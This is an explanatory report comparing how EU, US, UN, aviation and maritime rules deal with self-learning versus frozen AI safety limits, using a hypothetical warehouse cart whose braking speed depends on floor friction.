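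Aviation mostly avoids the question of recertifying a changing system by requiring learning to finish before approval. The 2024 machine learning guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, covers models trained offline and frozen before approval. ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard from the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, covers the same kind of model. EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. None of these documents gives a manufacturer an established way to certify an aircraft that revises its own safety limits in service. The manufacturer would have to retrain the model on the ground and apply to have the new version approved as a design change.

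### Changes approved in advance

Regulators can also assess a change before it happens. The EU's AI Act does this for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 43(4), such a system normally needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. But if the system keeps learning after sale, changes don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

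Under Recital 128 of the Act, a system counts as new if its operating system or purpose changes, because such a change can affect whether it complies. Automatic learning that adapts how the system does its job does not make it new, provided that the assessment already covered that learning.

How useful the exception is depends on how precisely the provider describes the learning. "The speed limit adapts to site conditions" would cover almost any change and leave an assessor nothing to test. "The limit stays between 2.48 and 3.40 metres per second, and the cart calculates it from a braking test between two fixed posts" can be tested at both ends of the range. A manufacturer has a reason to prefer the first description because it will cover more later changes. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, uses recruitment software and a medical device as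 its examples of substantial modification, and neither example involves a vehicle that must brake on a wet floor.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems.

| High-risk system | Example | Main rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for uses listed in the Act | Software that controls safe pressure in a town's water pipes | 2 December 2027 |
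| Safety components of regulated products | Software that limits the dose from an insulin pump | 2 August 2028 |

Article 43 of the Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it has little effect until the postponed rules for determining which systems are high-risk also apply.

The same law left only a few of the AI Act's articles applying directly to AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine, and Article 43 isn't among them. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. The list doesn't include the exception for planned learning, so the carts depend on the words "foreseen or planned" in the Machinery Regulation's definition,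 which probably lead to the same result.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA authorises the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new marketing application for each one, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), updates a December 2024 version, which Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) describes as particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time.

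According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan describes the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. The FDA does not approve warehouse carts, but its format suits the learning cart well.

| Part of the plan | What it could contain for the cart |
|---|---|
| Planned modifications | The speed limit may move between 2.48 and 3.40 m/s as measured friction moves between 0.25 and 0.6. The required stopping distance stays at 2.0 m. |
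| Method | The cart does a low-speed braking test every morning. It lowers the limit immediately and raises it only after a separate test that its learning software can't alter. |
| Impact | If true friction is 0.50 and the estimate is 0.03 too high, the cart stops 6 cm beyond the permitted distance. The limit therefore needs a margin for measurement error. |

US law lets the FDA approve such a plan only if the device remains safe and effective without the planned changes. If the same condition applied to the carts, a manufacturer couldn't sell them with a limit of 3.40 and rely on later learning to make them safe in winter. It would have to set the starting limit at 2.48 and treat higher speeds as the planned change. If learning stopped working, the cart could fall back to its starting limit and still be safe, at least within the range of friction the plan covers.

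This is a sensible condition for an unattended machine, though it reduces speed in the first summer. It also protects against a missed update, which the EU's exception for learning systems doesn't do by itself. Article 43(4) determines whether an adaptation needs a new assessment, so it doesn't apply when a system's updates have stopped and there is no adaptation to assess.

### Who decides

Under most of these rules, the manufacturer first decides whether a change is large enough to involve anyone else. Under UN Regulation 156, for example, it contacts the approval authority only after finding that an update affects the approval. The manufacturer knows the product best, but it also saves time and money by deciding that a change is minor. An authority can disagree later, usually after an audit or an accident.

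The new UN rules on automated driving, adopted in June 2026 (UN News, 2026), rely heavily on checking the manufacturer's organisation. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system, and show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. In session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-fail tests.

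After the June vote, the United Nations (2026) notified governments of the main regulation, draft Regulation 185, on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, is for countries such as the United States that don't use the UN's approval system. According to the US road safety agency's notice, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (NHTSA, 2026), each country is expected to begin incorporating such a text into its own rules, and any country that finds it can't must explain why in writing.

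In the United States, vehicle manufacturers certify their own compliance, and no federal authority approves a vehicle model before sale. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027. Possible topics include continuous safety monitoring and improvements after deployment.

Some governments would like organisational audits to replace more of the individual approvals. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle rules, summarises a Dutch proposal from October 2026 for an "AI management system". The system would cover a company's data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring, so that each model update would not need a new approval. This could remove months of waiting for a manufacturer that releases a new network every month.

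An auditor can check that a company has a good procedure for reviewing updates, but for the learning cart, most of the work would still have to be done on site, because no employee reviews the cart's new speed limit in month four. The procedure would have to include the cart's own test, with the range and the response to a failed test fixed beforehand. Otherwise, the audit would cover the company's releases but miss the changes the cart makes between them.

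### Monitoring between assessments

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, and to check that it still complies with the Act. The Commission had to adopt a compulsory template for the monitoring plan, but the European Union dropped that requirement in 2026 to give providers more flexibility. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

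Machinery will get equivalent duties only when the Commission's new requirements apply, so a cart sold in spring 2027 could work for more than a year under the Machinery Regulation without them. The regulation already includes some related requirements. CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, from the European farm machinery association, notes that the risk assessment for a self-evolving machine must consider its behaviour after sale, especially its tasks and the space it moves in. The machine must also store data whenever safety software makes a decision. The learning cart's log would show an investigator when the limit changed and which measurements caused it, but nobody is required to read the log in month four.

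Monitoring duties for driverless vehicles are more active. The 2022 EU regulation distinguishes between monitoring, in which the manufacturer collects evidence about safety on the road, and reporting, in which it passes evidence to the authorities. The draft UN rules go further by requiring manufacturers to investigate safety-relevant events, report them, and use what they learn to revise their list of hazards, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* covers both short-term and periodic reports. Periodic reports are more useful for an unattended machine, because a limit can be out of date for months without causing an event that requires a report.

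The manufacturer can use the safety performance indicators that UL 4600 requires to test an assumption about the yard as easily as one about the cart. If it had set a threshold for friction, the frozen cart would have crossed it long before month four. But UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, is a voluntary standard and gives no authority the power to stop the cart. The response therefore depends on the manufacturer or a contract.

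Some indicators distinguish crashes from normal driving better than others. In October 2026, the European Commission presented the UN group with a study that tested indicators on driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that, given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, the indicator ranks the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

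These are good scores for recognising danger in traffic, but they don't measure how early an indicator reveals that a safety limit has gone out of date. In the yard, an indicator based on near misses would give about one useful reading a week, while the morning braking test gives one every day.

All these arrangements also assume that data reaches the manufacturer. A machine that makes contact once a month can keep perfect records and still work for four weeks with a problem any engineer would recognise. The UN group has started to consider a related case, in which the remote support a vehicle expects isn't available, and a British paper from October 2026 suggests possible requirements for how the vehicle should behave. The European Commission has proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such a plan would be useful if every frozen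 cart in a cold region became unsafe in the same week, provided the company could reach them.

### When only the surroundings change

The frozen cart is a harder case for the rules because the product hasn't changed. The definitions of a substantial modification in the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation don't cover a yard that gets slippery. Monitoring after sale may reveal the problem, and the manufacturer may then have to correct it, but the change of season doesn't itself trigger a new assessment.

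Limits on operating conditions come closest to filling this gap. An approval for a driverless vehicle applies only within a stated range of places, weather, times and road conditions. When conditions move outside that range, the vehicle usually has to come to a safe stop, even if every part of it is working.

That works only if the description includes the thing that changed. According to Sidley, manufacturers must describe geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather and lighting. If the frozen cart's description were "outdoor concrete, dry or wet, above freezing", it would still cover a cold, leafy yard with a friction of 0.32. "Friction of at least 0.6" would exclude the yard, but the cart would then have to keep measuring friction. A system that has stopped learning should therefore keep taking the measurements that would show its frozen limit to be wrong.

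The EU's 2022 regulation allows a vehicle to reduce its speed temporarily in response to the road surface. A van that slows down on ice is following its approved design, so slowing down is not a modification. The learning cart does much the same thing, but over four months instead of seconds. Relearning is normal operation if the approval defines the speed limit as the result of a fixed formula applied to the friction the cart measures, but it is a change to the product if the approval defines 3.40 metres per second as part of the design. The manufacturer can specify which applies in the documentation before the first sale.

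Ships have a simpler safeguard in regular surveys, which happen whether or not anybody has reported a change. A classification society, the private body that checks a ship's condition against technical rules, surveys each ship every year and much more thoroughly every five years. The same schedule would eventually cover the frozen cart, but an annual survey can take place up to three months before or after its due date. If both carts entered service on the same day, the surveyor would arrive between five and eleven months after the problem in month four.

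Annual surveys also require someone to come aboard, which is difficult when a vessel spends months at sea without a crew. The International Maritime Organization planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous ships in May 2026, with a compulsory version to follow in 2032. Until then, much of the detail depends on the ship's country of registration and its classification society.

Aviation combines scheduled maintenance with orders to the whole fleet. When an aviation authority learns of an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it can issue an airworthiness directive that requires every operator to inspect, repair or restrict those aircraft, even if they haven't changed since approval. Such directives would suit a fault that many frozen machines share, but an authority is unlikely to hear about a local hazard such as one slippery yard.

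The EU's 2009 directive on work equipment also puts duties on employers. It requires inspections of equipment that deteriorates in dangerous ways, and special inspections after exceptional events that could make equipment unsafe, such as natural phenomena or long periods without use. A severe frost could reasonably count as such an event, but four months of gradual cooling probably wouldn't. This duty may be the most direct reason in EU law for somebody to go and check the frozen cart, but it is easy to overlook because it is part of workplace law, not the rules on selling machines.

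The table compares the two carts, as if each set of rules applied to them.

| Rules | Learning cart lowers its limit | Frozen cart in a more slippery yard |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | No new assessment if the manufacturer planned for it | No new assessment |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems it covers directly | No new assessment if the provider described the change in advance | No new assessment, but the provider must monitor performance |
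| FDA plan | No new application if the authorised plan covers it | No change for the plan to cover, but the device must be safe without updates |
| UN Regulation 156 | Probably not an update, since there is no package | Not an update |
| Driverless vehicle rules | Depends on whether the approval covers the formula or the value | Must stop relying on the approval outside its operating conditions |
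| EASA's guidance | No established way to approve learning in service | Scheduled maintenance, or an order to the whole fleet |
| Ship classification | Examined at the next survey | Examined at the next survey |
| US Directive 3000.09 | New testing | No new testing for a change of season alone |

Only the weapons directive clearly requires retesting the learning cart, and the driverless vehicle rules are the most likely to stop the frozen cart in time. Neither set of rules would apply to a real cart in a private yard.

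### Frozen models and frozen limits

Regulators have good reasons for preferring models that don't change. A test result describes a particular version, and when every unit runs that version, an authority can test a few and draw conclusions about the rest. The EU's 2022 regulation defines a vehicle type as vehicles that don't differ in features that significantly influence the driving system's performance. If a company sells 100 learning carts to 100 yards, the carts may have 100 different speed limits after four months, and tests on one cart would provide less evidence about the others.

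Accidents are also easier to investigate when the model is fixed. Japan's October 2026 paper to the UN group discusses driving systems in which a single AI model does everything from seeing the road to choosing an action, and lists limited visibility into decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty finding the cause of an accident as concerns. Those concerns apply even to a frozen network. If the network also changes every night, investigators first have to recover the version that was running when the accident happened.

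The EU's transition rules give manufacturers another reason to leave a design unchanged. Under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk system already on the market before the new obligations begin generally doesn't have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. Manufacturers can also keep selling new units of the same model without new certification. This avoids retesting products that people already use, but it makes improving them more expensive than leaving them unchanged. A company might keep an old braking model in production because replacing it would bring the whole system under the new law.

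Developers can object that risk still changes when a model is frozen. The frozen cart is a simple example, since its test report still describes the cart accurately but is now wrong about the yard. Real machines have had the same problem over much shorter periods. For example, the fixed-model safety filter on AL-Sunni and colleagues' quadrotor usually failed in wind from a fan.

The developers have a strong objection to freezing a number such as the speed limit, which depends on something outside the machine. The objection is much weaker as an argument for letting a whole driving network retrain without approval. The cart can adapt its speed to friction with one formula and one measurement, and an assessor can test that formula across the full range of friction before sale. Nobody can test every network that four months of retraining might produce, so the regulators' case for freezing is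 strongest for the network.

A manufacturer can satisfy much of both by fixing the method for calculating the limit and letting its value change. The approval would cover the formula, the range, the braking test, the time limit on each result and the fallback when a result expires. The cart should slow to a crawl or stop if conditions fall outside the approved range, such as when frost cuts friction to 0.2, below the 0.25 in the plan, because nobody has assessed the formula under those conditions. An inspector should also be able to read the current limit and the date of the last test as easily as the software version.

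Existing law could allow this arrangement under the EU's exception for planned learning or under the FDA's plans, but neither was written for a robot that works for months without contact. The UN group's plans for further work on automated driving include "system updates and thresholds", according to GlobalAutoRegs. Until there are specific rules, the manufacturer has to persuade an assessor that the permitted range is safe at both ends and that the cart will detect when it has left that range.
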